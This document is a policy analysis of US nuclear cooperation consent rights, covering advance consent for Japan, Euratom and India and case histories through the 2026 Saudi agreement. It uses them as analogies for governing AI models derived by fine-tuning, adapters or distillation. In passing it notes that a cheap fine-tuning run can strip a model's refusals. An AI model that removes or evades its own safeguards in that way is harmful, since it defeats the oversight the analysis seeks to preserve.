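### Approval case by case

Before 1978, foreign governments asked for permission to retransfer or reprocess American fuel on a form called the MB-10. The United States granted these requests almost automatically, according to *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard* (Greenberg, 2019). Congress wanted a more careful review, so in 1978 it added Section 131 (*42 USC 2160*). An approval under this section is called a "subsequent arrangement" because it comes after the main agreement.

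The first was for Japan. In August 1978 the Department of Energy told Congress that Japan had asked to send used fuel to the United Kingdom for reprocessing. To approve such a request, the Secretary of Energy needs the Secretary of State's agreement and must consult the Defense Department and the NRC. At least 15 days before the approval takes effect, the Secretary of Energy must publish a notice in the Federal Register, with a finding that the approval will not be "inimical to the common defense and security". When the fuel is going for reprocessing, the secretary must also send the foreign affairs committees of both houses a report giving the reasons, and wait for 15 days of continuous session.

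Shipping the plutonium back requires another approval. If the shipment contains more than 500 grams of plutonium, a sixteenth of a significant quantity, the United States must again report to Congress and wait. Congress can object during these waiting periods, but it can stop an approval only by passing a law.

Section 131 sets a stricter test for approving reprocessing in plants that had not handled power-reactor fuel before 10 March 1978, and for sending more than 500 grams of the resulting plutonium to a non-nuclear-weapon state. The secretaries of energy and state must judge that the approval will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation "beyond that which exists at the time that approval is requested". They must give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would have timely warning of a diversion, well before the state could turn the material into a bomb. For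 plants that had handled such fuel before that date, the Secretary of Energy need only "attempt to ensure" comparable conditions.

### Approval for a whole programme

The Carter administration reviewed every request separately. Foreign governments disliked the delays, and a utility planning decades of reprocessing could not be sure that the next shipment would get permission. In 1982 the Reagan administration announced that it would approve some programmes in advance. It began by giving Sweden and Norway in 1984, and Finland in 1985, 30-year consent to send used fuel to reprocessing plants in the United Kingdom and France, but they had to ask again if they wanted the plutonium back.

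**Japan** got much more in 1988. Under the main agreement, it may reprocess American-obligated fuel "if the parties agree". A companion agreement, reprinted in GAO's opinion *B-230201* (1988), gives that consent for the full term. The consent covers listed plants in Japan, shipments of used fuel to Europe, and the return of the plutonium. Japan can add a planned plant by notifying the United States, which must acknowledge the notice within 30 days. The acknowledgment may only confirm receipt. But Japan must first arrange IAEA safeguards that either fit a concept agreed with the United States or match those at a similar listed plant. This gives the United States some influence over new types of plant.

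The agreement's first 30 years ended in July 2018. It now continues until either side ends it on six months' notice (Associated Press, 2018). Ending it would also end the companion agreement, but the requirement for American consent would survive. This gives the United States more leverage over Japanese reprocessing than it had before 2018, although a duty to make long-term arrangements for consent would also survive.

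**Euratom** received advance consent from the United States in 1996. The agreement lists activities that "may be carried out", including reprocessing at four plants in France and the United Kingdom. It does not use the word "consent", but GAO's *Proposed U.S.-EURATOM Agreement* (1996) concludes that its wording is enough to give American approval. The papers sent to the U.S. Congress with the agreement cited Europe's advanced nuclear industry, its long record of cooperation and its close ties with the United States to justify the approval.

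**India** also insisted on advance consent, partly as a sign of its status as an advanced nuclear state, according to the Arms Control Association's *India, U.S. Agree on Terms for Reprocessing*. The United States at first resisted because a 1982 presidential decision had limited such consent to Europe and Japan, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Moving Forward on the U.S.-India Nuclear Deal* (2010). It then gave consent in the agreement itself (U.S. Department of State, *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement*, 2007), provided that India built a new reprocessing plant under IAEA safeguards and the two governments agreed on procedures. Those procedures, *Arrangements and Procedures* (2010), allow two such plants. India had built neither when the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* described the arrangement, so the consent had not yet had any practical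 effect.

| | Japan | Euratom | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | 1988 | 1996 | 2008, procedures agreed in 2010 |
| **Term** | 30 years, then until either side gives notice | 30 years, then five-year renewals | 40 years, then ten-year renewals |
| **Reprocessing plants** | Listed plants in Japan, the UK and France | Four listed plants in the UK and France | Two new plants in India |
| **Adding a plant at home** | Notice to the US | Notice to the US, with a chance to consult | New arrangement, which must go to Congress |
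| **Grounds for suspension** | Exceptional cases, such as a breach of the NPT | Objective evidence of a serious threat or sharply higher proliferation risk | Serious threat to national security or to the plant's physical protection |

All three agreements make it difficult to suspend consent. Only the highest level of government may decide to do so, and the suspension must be as short as possible. If the United States suspended the consent it gave India for more than six months, it would have to discuss compensation for the harm to the Indian economy.

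**China** is a nuclear-weapon state, so the United States need not secure safeguards on all of China's peaceful nuclear material or a right of return. The conditions on retransfer and reprocessing still apply. Congress controlled this trade mainly through export licences. It approved the first agreement with China in 1985, but barred licences until the president had certified that China would use the items only for peaceful purposes and had reported on its non-proliferation policies. Congress suspended cooperation again after the Tiananmen Square crackdown in 1989. President Clinton gave the certification in January 1998, and the agreement could operate from that March, more than twelve years after its approval. The successor agreement runs from 2015 to 2045.

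The warning test in Section 131 has little bearing on China because it concerns how soon a state without nuclear weapons could make one. GAO reasoned in 1988 that reprocessing in a nuclear-weapon state adds risk only because the state has more plutonium to guard. That assumes the extra plutonium stays in civil use, but a state that is enlarging its arsenal could also want it for weapons.

Some buyers have accepted much tighter terms than Section 123a requires. In its 2009 agreement, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich or reprocess on its territory. The promise covers uranium from every supplier, whereas an ordinary consent right covers only material connected to the United States.

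Australia's practice resembles the American one. Australia requires consent for retransfer, reprocessing and enrichment to 20 per cent or more, and has given Japan and Euratom advance consent to reprocess. According to Varnum's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation as Nonproliferation*, most other suppliers treat the looser Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines as their conditions for trade, and many decide on each transfer separately, without a general agreement.

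### Whether advance consent gives the right away

President Reagan told Congress in 1987 that the agreement with Japan met all the statutory requirements (Reagan Library, 1987). GAO said in a 1988 opinion that it failed conditions 5 and 7 and the timely warning test. The NRC and the Secretary of Defense opposed the agreement, and majorities of both foreign affairs committees challenged it.

The critics start from the words "prior approval", which Greenberg argues refer to a decision the United States makes later, when it knows what the buyer wants to do. If the United States can give its approval in the agreement itself, the agreement has the same effect as one with no approval requirement, and Congress would have had no reason to demand that requirement. The name "subsequent arrangement" also implies that approval comes after the agreement.

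The State and Energy departments argued that the consent given to Japan applied only while its activities continued to meet the criteria in American law. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which assessed the agreement for the president, saw no difference in substance between this and a promise to approve requests under the same conditions. GAO accepted part of the government's case, because the Act does not specify which document must contain an approval or require a separate review of every shipment. Condition 7 also requires prior approval for enrichment, yet the agreement with Japan permits enrichment below 20 per cent in its main text. If Greenberg is right that an agreement can never contain an approval, that clause is unlawful too, although GAO did not object to it.

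GAO mainly objected that Congress would lose its regular review. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency disagreed because Congress gets up to 90 days to examine an agreement, compared with 15 for a subsequent arrangement. GAO rejected this argument with good reason, since Congress would get its 90 days only once, in 1988, and would have no review when Japan opened a new plant fifteen years later. GAO pointed out that Section 131 already offers a compromise, in which the agreement sets the conditions and the United States quickly approves each request that meets them. Japan would have had predictable terms, and Congress would still have received its reports.

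### Timely warning

Timely warning is more demanding than the IAEA's aim of timely detection. A Senate report on the 1978 law described timely warning as enough notice for "an adequate diplomatic response". The IAEA tries to detect a diversion within the time a state would need to convert the material for a weapon, which it estimates at one to three weeks for plutonium oxide. An inspector who discovered a diversion on the twentieth day of a three-week conversion would meet that aim but leave governments one day to respond.

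Separated plutonium would find it very hard to pass a purely technical warning test, so the result depends largely on which other factors the government may count. The State and Energy departments considered a wide range of technical and political factors and concluded that Japan would have to reassign key staff and obtain equipment it did not have, which the United States would probably notice. Leonard Weiss, a Senate aide who worked on non-proliferation, thought the test was essentially technical. GAO took a middle view, allowing political factors only if they helped the United States learn of a diversion sooner or respond in time. Greenberg adds that a country's general trustworthiness already counts in the wider judgement about proliferation risk. If trustworthiness also decided the warning test, Congress would have had no reason to make that test a separate factor.

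The critics have the stronger argument on this issue. The departments' point about missing equipment is fair even on a technical view, because the IAEA's estimate assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. But their point described Japan in 1987, and the consent was to last until 2018. Nobody could know what equipment Japan would have in 2010, or how friendly the two governments would be. The statute compares the risk with the risk "at the time that approval is requested", which is hard to apply to a plant that will open twenty years after the request.

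An AI agreement that copied the test would allow far less time. The fine-tuning run in the earlier example needs 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, which would take a little over an hour on 64 chips that each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. No government could organise a diplomatic response in that time, so warning would have to come from signs of preparation or from controls on who holds the weights.

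### How the dispute ended

Three members of Congress and six public interest groups sued over the Nordic consents, but a federal court dismissed the case in 1985 as a political question. In March 1988 the Senate voted 53 to 30 against a resolution to block the agreement with Japan. In 1996 GAO found that the advance approvals in the Euratom agreement satisfied Section 123, and noted that Congress had not restricted such approvals in the eight years since the Japanese agreement. GAO did not apply the timely warning test that time. Greenberg still thinks the policy is mistaken, but accepts that a court would now almost certainly uphold it.

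How much the United States gave up depends on the partner. Japan had previously needed American approval for each request, so the United States lost real control. Euratom's 1958 agreement had not required American consent for reprocessing, and presidents had waived the 1978 requirements every year to keep trade going. The 1996 agreement gave the United States a new right of suspension, though GAO found it hard to imagine a situation serious enough to use it.

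Advance consent also changes what happens when a government does nothing. Under case-by-case approval, the buyer has to wait until the United States agrees, whereas advance consent lets the buyer proceed unless the United States intervenes. To intervene, the United States must find exceptional circumstances, consult its partner and accept the diplomatic damage of stopping a friendly country's programme. AI developers might still need advance consent, because they can make derived models far faster than officials could review them. The conditions attached to that consent and the grounds for suspending it would then matter more than the formal right to refuse.

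### Refusing and verifying

A supplier can hold a consent right without knowing what the buyer is doing. GAO reported that the American tracking system might not have correct data on the location or condition of exported material. Under an arrangement being negotiated in 1996, Euratom would report one annual total for all its American-obligated material, with no figures for individual countries or plants. If a plant reprocessed American-obligated fuel without permission, the United States might have to learn of it from IAEA or Euratom inspectors, or from its own intelligence.

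Inspectors have no power to approve or refuse reprocessing. If a state declares the plant and accounts for the plutonium, the IAEA can report that everything is in order even though the supplier has forbidden the reprocessing. The supplier can also refuse for reasons unrelated to diversion, such as a political crisis in the buyer's region. Buyers have tried to limit that freedom. The minutes to the agreement with Japan forbid either government to use its rights for commercial advantage or to interfere in the other's nuclear policy. India can call for urgent consultations if the United States refuses an authorisation or takes more than four months to decide.

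The agreement with Japan also requires the two governments to arrange equivalent safeguards themselves if the IAEA stops applying its own, which could mean American inspectors in Japanese plants. If a third country has equivalent rights over the same material, Japan and the United States may agree to let that country exercise those rights for both suppliers. A Japanese utility whose uranium carries both American and Australian obligations could then need one government's decision instead of two.

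## The record: what supplier consent has prevented and what it has not

India's nuclear test of May 1974 used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The nine conditions in Section 123a of the US Atomic Energy Act are largely a response to that test. The United States has since used its consent rights with Japan and South Korea, with mixed results. In 2026 it signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia that keeps those rights but relaxes other demands.

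### India: a promise without inspectors

In April 1956, Canada agreed to give India the reactor later called CIRUS as development aid. The reactor had a thermal output of 40 megawatts and used heavy water, and the United States sold India about 19 tonnes of it. India promised Canada to use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, and made a similar promise to the United States about the heavy water. The IAEA did not exist yet, and neither supplier arranged its own inspections or secured a right to approve reprocessing.

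CIRUS started up in 1960. If it ran 70 per cent of the time, the rule of thumb for natural-uranium reactors gives about 9 kilograms of plutonium a year, slightly more than one significant quantity. India made fuel for it from domestic uranium and separated the plutonium in its own plant at Trombay. INFCIRC/66 would still have covered that plutonium if the reactor had been under safeguards, but CIRUS was not.

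Both suppliers warned India before the test. In 1970 the United States told India that using the plutonium in any explosive would break the heavy water contract, and in 1971 the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, gave a similar warning. India did not accept this reading and called its 1974 test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The term was more plausible then than it sounds now, because American and Soviet engineers were studying explosions for digging canals and the NPT provides for sharing the benefits of peaceful explosions. The suppliers had the better technical argument, because a device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city. Their legal position was weaker, because they had given their interpretation more than a decade after signing and could not amend the contracts on their own.

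Consent rights therefore did not fail at CIRUS, because the suppliers had none to use. The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 addressed the gaps one by one:

| Gap in the 1956 terms | American law after 1978 |
|---|---|
| "Peaceful" left undefined | Express ban on nuclear explosives of any kind |
| No inspections | Safeguards for as long as the buyer holds the items |
| No say over reprocessing | Prior American approval |
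| No remedy after a test | Right to demand return, and a cut-off of further exports unless the president waives it |
| Other Indian plants uninspected | Safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material in non-nuclear-weapon states |

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days of the test and ended it in 1976. Later that year it limited new sales to non-nuclear-weapon states that had joined the NPT or accepted equivalent safeguards on their whole programme. The cut-off hurt India but did not make it return anything. India finished a half-built Canadian power reactor in Rajasthan by itself, several years late, and based its later reactors on the Canadian design. The Soviet Union sold India heavy water but, like Canada, insisted on IAEA safeguards. CIRUS ran until the end of 2010, and Canada never recovered any of the plutonium.

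### Japan: a delay, then a stockpile

In 1977 Japan was about to open a reprocessing plant at Tokai, which it had built with French technology. Nearly all the fuel the plant would process contained American enriched uranium. Under its 1968 cooperation agreement with the United States, Japan could reprocess that fuel only after the same kind of "joint determination" that Tarapur required.

President Jimmy Carter announced that April that the United States would indefinitely defer commercial reprocessing at home, and he wanted other countries to hold back too. Japan has little uranium of its own and regarded plutonium fuel as essential to its energy security. Mike Mansfield, the American ambassador in Tokyo, urged Carter to compromise for the sake of the alliance. In September the two governments agreed on a trial:

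- Tokai could process up to 99 tonnes of American-origin fuel over two years.
- Japan would postpone a plant for turning the separated plutonium into pure oxide.
- Japan would experiment with methods that kept plutonium mixed with uranium.

Even this limited trial would have involved about 570 kilograms of plutonium, or some 70 significant quantities, assuming its 99 tonnes of used fuel held half as much plutonium per tonne as fuel from a typical modern reactor. The conversion plant that Japan eventually opened in the 1980s made an equal mixture of uranium and plutonium oxides instead of pure plutonium oxide. Japan would probably not have made this design change without American pressure, but it improved security only modestly, because the IAEA estimates that both materials take the same time to convert into weapon components.

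The United States extended the trial several times, until it gave advance consent in 1988 and Japan no longer had to ask. Japan then separated plutonium, mostly in Europe, faster than its reactors could use it. Its stock peaked at about 48 tonnes in 2015 and stood at about 44 tonnes at the end of 2024, roughly 5,500 significant quantities. About four-fifths of it was in the United Kingdom and France. A much larger Japanese plant at Rokkasho, designed to separate up to 8 tonnes a year, has been delayed for decades, which has probably limited the stock more than any American decision.

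The United States still had some influence. In 2016, Japan shipped 331 kilograms of plutonium from a research facility to the United States under a voluntary 2014 arrangement. In July 2018, as the agreement's first 30 years ended and amid American concern about Japan's plutonium stock, Japan's Atomic Energy Commission adopted a policy of reducing the stock and not letting it exceed its level at the time, about 47 tonnes. Neither step relied on the formal right to refuse reprocessing or demand material back.

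Whether American consent worked in Japan depends on what it was meant to prevent. Inspectors have found no diversion to weapons, but consent did not prevent the large civil plutonium stockpile that Carter had feared. Case-by-case approval would have let Washington ask what each batch of plutonium was for.

### South Korea: a long refusal and a change of policy

South Korea ordered a reprocessing plant from France in 1975, while it was secretly pursuing nuclear weapons. The United States had no consent right over a French plant, so it threatened to withhold finance for a South Korean power reactor and warned that the purchase would damage the military alliance. It also pressed France and Canada, another reactor supplier. South Korea cancelled the order in January 1976. This use of financial and military leverage was the most successful of the American interventions described here.

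For the next four decades South Korea built one of the world's largest reactor fleets without an enrichment or reprocessing plant. One reason was that the United States refused to let it reprocess American-obligated fuel. Another was the 1992 declaration in which both Koreas renounced such plants. But consent rights did not stop small secret experiments. In 2004, while preparing its first reports under an additional protocol, South Korea disclosed that scientists had separated under a gram of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium with lasers in 2000. The plutonium had formed in a research reactor of American design.

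South Korea wanted the advance consent that Japan had. A 20-year agreement that took effect in November 2015 gave it part of this. South Korea could send used fuel to Europe for reprocessing and carry out the first stage of electrochemical recycling in listed laboratories, but it could not recover the plutonium. It could enrich uranium to below 20 per cent only if the two governments agreed after consultations in a high-level commission, and for ten years they did not.

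The American position changed in November 2025, when the United States said in a joint statement after a summit that it supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for civil purposes, within the existing agreement and American law. The statement also covered trade, investment and nuclear-powered submarines. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), the two governments were negotiating the scope of an enrichment programme in September 2026, and the United States did not plan to supply the technology. The text of the 2015 agreement had not changed, but a new president wanted to use the same consent right differently, as part of a wider bargain.

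### Saudi Arabia: consent before the first reactor

Saudi Arabia has no operating reactor. It has an unfuelled research reactor and plans for two large power reactors, for which it has sought bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies. Talks with the United States stalled for more than a decade because Saudi Arabia would not renounce enrichment and reprocessing or adopt an additional protocol. The Trump administration dropped both demands. The American and Saudi energy ministers signed a 30-year agreement on 20 and 22 July 2026, and the administration sent it to Congress on 24 August. Congress published it as House Document 119-191.

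According to FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026), the U.S.-Saudi agreement contains the usual consent rights and ban on military use, but its treatment of enrichment is unusual. Uranium that the United States supplies, or that American equipment produces, "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing", but only after a two-year joint study of enrichment and conversion that starts when the agreement takes effect. Any enrichment in Saudi Arabia with American technology must stay at or below 5 per cent uranium-235, and the two governments must complete a second study before they can raise the limit to 20 per cent. Saudi Arabia therefore lacks the kind of advance consent that Japan has. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, notes that the agreement does not oblige the United States to supply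 sensitive technology, though it is odd to set out a path to enrichment for a country without a working reactor.

A second route may exist outside the published text. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that, if the study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia may pursue it alone or with another foreign partner after ten years. The details may be in one of two side letters that remain classified. An ordinary consent right would not have stopped Saudi Arabia from enriching its own uranium in its own machines, although critics treat this arrangement as a concession. If the report is accurate, the ten years are a temporary restriction on the whole Saudi programme, whereas in 2009 the United Arab Emirates accepted a restriction with no end date.

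#### Inspections limited to joint projects

The American and Saudi governments negotiated a bilateral safeguards agreement for the IAEA to carry out in place of an additional protocol. The agency's board must approve it before any cooperation begins. Inspectors may visit "covered sites", where American-Saudi nuclear work takes place, with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on site. Saudi Arabia must describe each building and its activities, list relevant imports and exports, and submit a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle.

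These extra powers apply only where there is a link to the United States, much as item-specific safeguards apply only to what is on a list. Saudi Arabia's comprehensive agreement covers all its nuclear material, but neither it nor the bilateral agreement gives inspectors routine access to a Saudi workshop that develops centrifuges without uranium and without American help. Under an additional protocol, inspectors could ask to visit the workshop. The bilateral agreement does not appear to let them visit undeclared sites. If a visit to a covered site leaves a question open, the two governments promise only to consult the agency about how to resolve it.

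#### The administration's case and its critics

The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) presents the two agreements as the legal basis for a partnership worth billions of dollars over several decades. The administration expects work for American companies, probably including reactors from Westinghouse, and wants to draw Saudi Arabia away from Chinese and Russian suppliers. It argues that the agreement meets high non-proliferation standards. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has played down the enrichment clause, saying there is no near-term reason to bring enrichment to a country without a reactor.

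Supporters also say that the strictest terms were never the normal ones. Menton agrees, since only two of the 26 American agreements in force, those with the Emirates and Taiwan, combine a ban on enrichment and reprocessing with a required additional protocol. But most partner countries do have a protocol. FDD counts 51 with one in force and two without, Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other through a joint agency.

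Critics cite the crown prince's 2018 statement that Saudi Arabia would seek a bomb if Iran developed one. The Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) warns that Saudi engineers could learn about enrichment even from an American-run plant, and that a future Saudi government could seize it. Reports have mentioned a "black box" plant that would keep Saudi staff away from the centrifuges, but the agreement does not require one. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state. Supplying it to Saudi Arabia would also depart from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2011 guidelines, which call for an additional protocol or an equivalent regional arrangement first.

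The critics are most persuasive on undeclared sites. A consent right over American uranium is of little use against a small hidden plant running on other uranium, which is the danger that led to the additional protocol. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *What a Potential US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement Could Mean* reports that the United States used to insist that states accept the protocol in full.

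The administration's argument about rivals is stronger for reactors than for enrichment. Other countries want to build Saudi reactors, and if one of them builds a reactor without American technology, American conditions won't apply to the reactor or its plutonium. But there is no public evidence that China or Russia has offered Saudi Arabia enrichment. Russia has a commercial reason not to offer it, because it prefers to sell fuel for the life of its reactors.

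#### Status in early December 2026

Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced a resolution to block the U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement on 15 October, according to Merkley's *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). At the start of December, they expected a Senate vote within days. The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) calls the resolution unlikely to pass both houses. Overriding a presidential veto would require two-thirds majorities. Longer recesses do not count toward the 90-day review period. In *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December, AGSI expected the agreement to enter into force later that month.

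That would not settle the matter. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and the two senators plan to keep trying to stop the agreement or add restrictions. Congress could make export licences conditional, as it did with China. President Trump has also said the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, although the agreement does not mention the accords.

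### Where the leverage came from

Consent rights had the most force when the buyer needed further supplies. Japan in 1977 needed enriched uranium from the United States to refuel its reactors, and few other sellers could have supplied it. India needed almost nothing more from abroad to run CIRUS, because it made the fuel itself and heavy water lasts for years with small additions. A state that holds a copy of a model's weights is in India's position, since it can fine-tune them without another delivery. A customer who uses a model on the developer's computers is closer to Japan's position, because the developer can withdraw access at any time.

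A supplier can also lose this leverage by using it. After Canada stopped supplying India, it had nothing further to withhold, and the American fuel cut-off at Tarapur let India argue that its own duties had lapsed. A supplier therefore gets more from a credible threat, as in South Korea in 1976, than from carrying it out. The threat to South Korea was credible partly because the country also relied on the United States for its defence, which India did not.

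Rival suppliers weaken consent rights mainly before the sale, when a buyer can still compare terms. Saudi Arabia held out for more than ten years and obtained most of what it wanted. The United States now has less to offer than it did in the 1970s, because it struggles to enrich enough uranium for its own reactors. One of the side letters to the Saudi agreement reportedly lets the kingdom use foreign companies that offer better terms, although the administration says the agreement secures a privileged place for American industry. The George W. Bush administration also predicted reactor sales when it negotiated with India, but no American company has sold India a reactor since that agreement took effect in 2008.

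A supplier can influence a rival's sales when the rival's product derives from its technology. South Korea's main export reactor derives from American technology, so selling it abroad can require American authorisation. The United Arab Emirates chose that reactor in December 2009, within days of bringing its strict agreement with the United States into force. Because the sale could need American authorisation, the Emirates had a good reason to accept American terms even though it was buying from South Korea.

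Concessions to one buyer also affect the others. The Emirati agreement allows the Emirates to ask for new terms if the United States gives a neighbour better ones, so the Saudi agreement could reopen the Emirates' promise, the strictest any American partner has made. India and South Korea created similar pressure earlier by comparing their terms with Japan's.

Cross-country statistical studies disagree on whether civil nuclear cooperation makes weapons programmes more likely. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) used data on more than 2,000 bilateral agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, and found that countries receiving civil nuclear help were more likely to begin weapons programmes, especially if they also faced security threats. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found the link overstated. It argued that an energy programme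 makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect, and that dependence on foreign supplies gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

Miller's explanation fits South Korea in 1976 well, and Fuhrmann's fits India. But neither study isolates the effect of consent rights, which would be hard to measure. The United States gives its loosest terms to allies it already trusts, so a good record under advance consent may be due more to the choice of partner than to the terms.

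## What counts as a model derived from another

Plutonium in a reactor forms in one main way, but one AI model can contribute to another in many ways. A developer can start from the existing model's weights, train on its answers, or use it only as an assistant while building a new model. A rule on derived models has to specify which of these uses count as derivation.

### When weights pass

An exact copy of a model behaves just like the original, so a rule on declared weights would achieve little if it exempted copies. Nuclear law has no equivalent rule because plutonium cannot be copied. Compressed copies differ slightly from the original. Quantisation, the most common compression method, stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 200 billion weights takes up 400 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 100 gigabytes at 4 bits, often with little loss of ability. Compressing a model resembles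 converting uranium from a gas into fuel pellets, which leaves the obligations on the uranium in place.

Continued pre-training works like fine-tuning but on a larger scale, with billions of tokens of new text, for instance on medicine or in another language. The rule on produced material suits both, because training makes the new model by changing the old one's weights, much as a reactor makes plutonium from the uranium in its fuel.

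Adapters leave the original weights alone and add a small set of new ones. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular version, the developer adds to a large grid of weights W the product of two thin grids, B and A:

adapted weights = W + B × A

If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the developer trains only 320,000 weights. A company can distribute the adapter as a separate file that contains none of the original weights, although it is useless without them. A rule that covered only models *containing* declared weights would not cover that file. INFCIRC/66 avoids a similar gap with the words "by the use of", which cover plutonium that forms outside the safeguarded fuel.

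Merging raises the same questions as fuel of mixed origin.

### When only outputs pass

In distillation, only the teacher model's answers pass to the student model. Training on synthetic data is a looser form of distillation, in which the developer asks a model to write textbooks, exercises or practice conversations and mixes these with other material.

Distillation resembles the conversion of domestic uranium by neutrons from purchased fuel, because the teacher model has to run to produce each answer the student is trained on. The words "by the use of" would therefore naturally cover a student model, and nobody would need to presume copying from a resemblance. The rule on copied plants is also an obvious precedent, but it is less close in this respect, because a state can copy a plant from drawings while the original is idle.

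### When only help passes

A model can also help build a successor without supplying text for it to imitate. It can grade the successor's answers during reinforcement learning, filter web pages for quality, or write the training code. Grades and filtering decisions are also outputs, but each conveys very little information, such as one score for a page of reasoning or a yes or no for a document. Thousands of scores can still change a model's behaviour considerably. Code conveys more information, but mostly about how to train a model rather than what the model should learn.

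The closest nuclear parallel is the know-how used to build a copy of a plant. By 2000 the Nuclear Suppliers Group's definition of technology included instruction, skills and working knowledge, so an adviser's help could count as technology. A similar definition for AI would cover any developer who had asked a declared model to fix a bug.

| Method | What passes | Nearest nuclear rule |
|---|---|---|
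| Exact copy | All the weights | None |
| Compression | The weights in altered form | Obligations that survive processing |
| Fine-tuning, continued pre-training | Weights, then adjusted | Produced material |
| Adapter | Nothing in the adapter file itself, which needs the original to run | Material produced "by the use of" safeguarded material |
| Merging | Weights from several models | Mixed origins |
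| Distillation, synthetic data | Outputs | Produced material or copied plants |
| Grading, filtering, coding | Help | Copied plants at most |

The legal scholars Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, also rank modifications by how far they depart from the supplied model. Customised prompts rank lowest, followed by changing settings and giving the model access to a company's documents, none of which alters the weights. Fine-tuning ranks higher, and distillation highest. This ranking suits their purpose of deciding when a customer has changed a model enough to take on a developer's duties. It is less suited to deciding which models count as derived, because a student model that has acquired its teacher's dangerous abilities matters for the abilities they share, however different its design.

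### California's vetoed bill

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, had a category for derived models. The text, which a database of AI laws reproduces as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), applied to "covered models" that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. A "covered model derivative" was any of these:

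- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy that someone had modified after training by means other than fine-tuning;
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million;
- a copy that someone had combined with other software.

The developer of a covered model had to take reasonable care that the model's derivatives did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a weapon. If another company used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune the model, the result was a new covered model and that company was its developer.

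The price floor in the third item looks like a drafting error. The bill's main thresholds imply a price of about $1 per 10¹⁸ operations. At that price, the fine-tuning run of 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations described earlier would cost about $120, so the item would not cover it, even though a run of that size can remove a model's refusals. The fourth item could be read to cover it, since a model needs other software to run, but that reading would make the third item's limits almost pointless.

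The definition did not include distillation, because a student model is not a copy of its teacher. The bill's duty to shut a model down also covered only derivatives that the developer still controlled, and a developer could not have recalled weights it had already published.

### New York's deleted clause

New York included a rule on distillation in the RAISE Act, a safety law for the largest models, and then removed it. The governor signed the act on 19 December 2025. According to the legal news site JD Supra, the signed version applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and to models distilled from them at a compute cost above $5 million. It defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities.

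At $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, $5 million buys 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The student model in the earlier example, with 10 billion weights, needed only 6 × 10²¹, which would cost about $6,000. Even with the cost of running the teacher included, the total would be around $50,000. The clause would have covered large commercial student models but missed cheap ones.

The governor negotiated changes with legislators and signed them on 27 March 2026, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version follows California's later safety law in which models it covers. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the whole article and does not mention distillation. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

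Under the new text, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Distillation leaves the teacher unchanged and trains a different model, which weakens the argument that it is a material modification. The legislature also removed an express clause on distillation, which weakens the argument further. A student therefore counts as a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

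The law counts all the computation in a model's training history when deciding whether it is a frontier model, but a developer is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. A small firm can therefore fine-tune a frontier model and produce another frontier model without taking on any of a frontier developer's duties.

### Europe's one-third test

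The EU's AI Act acknowledges that developers can fine-tune one model into a new one, but does not specify when they become the new model's "provider", the party with the legal duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) propose that someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the result if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. A US export rule of January 2025 set a comparable threshold at 25 per cent.

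The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same amount of new data takes more computation to train into a larger model. The earlier formula for training compute shows the effect. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the number of weights unchanged, so the weights cancel out:

modification compute ÷ original compute ≈ new tokens ÷ original tokens

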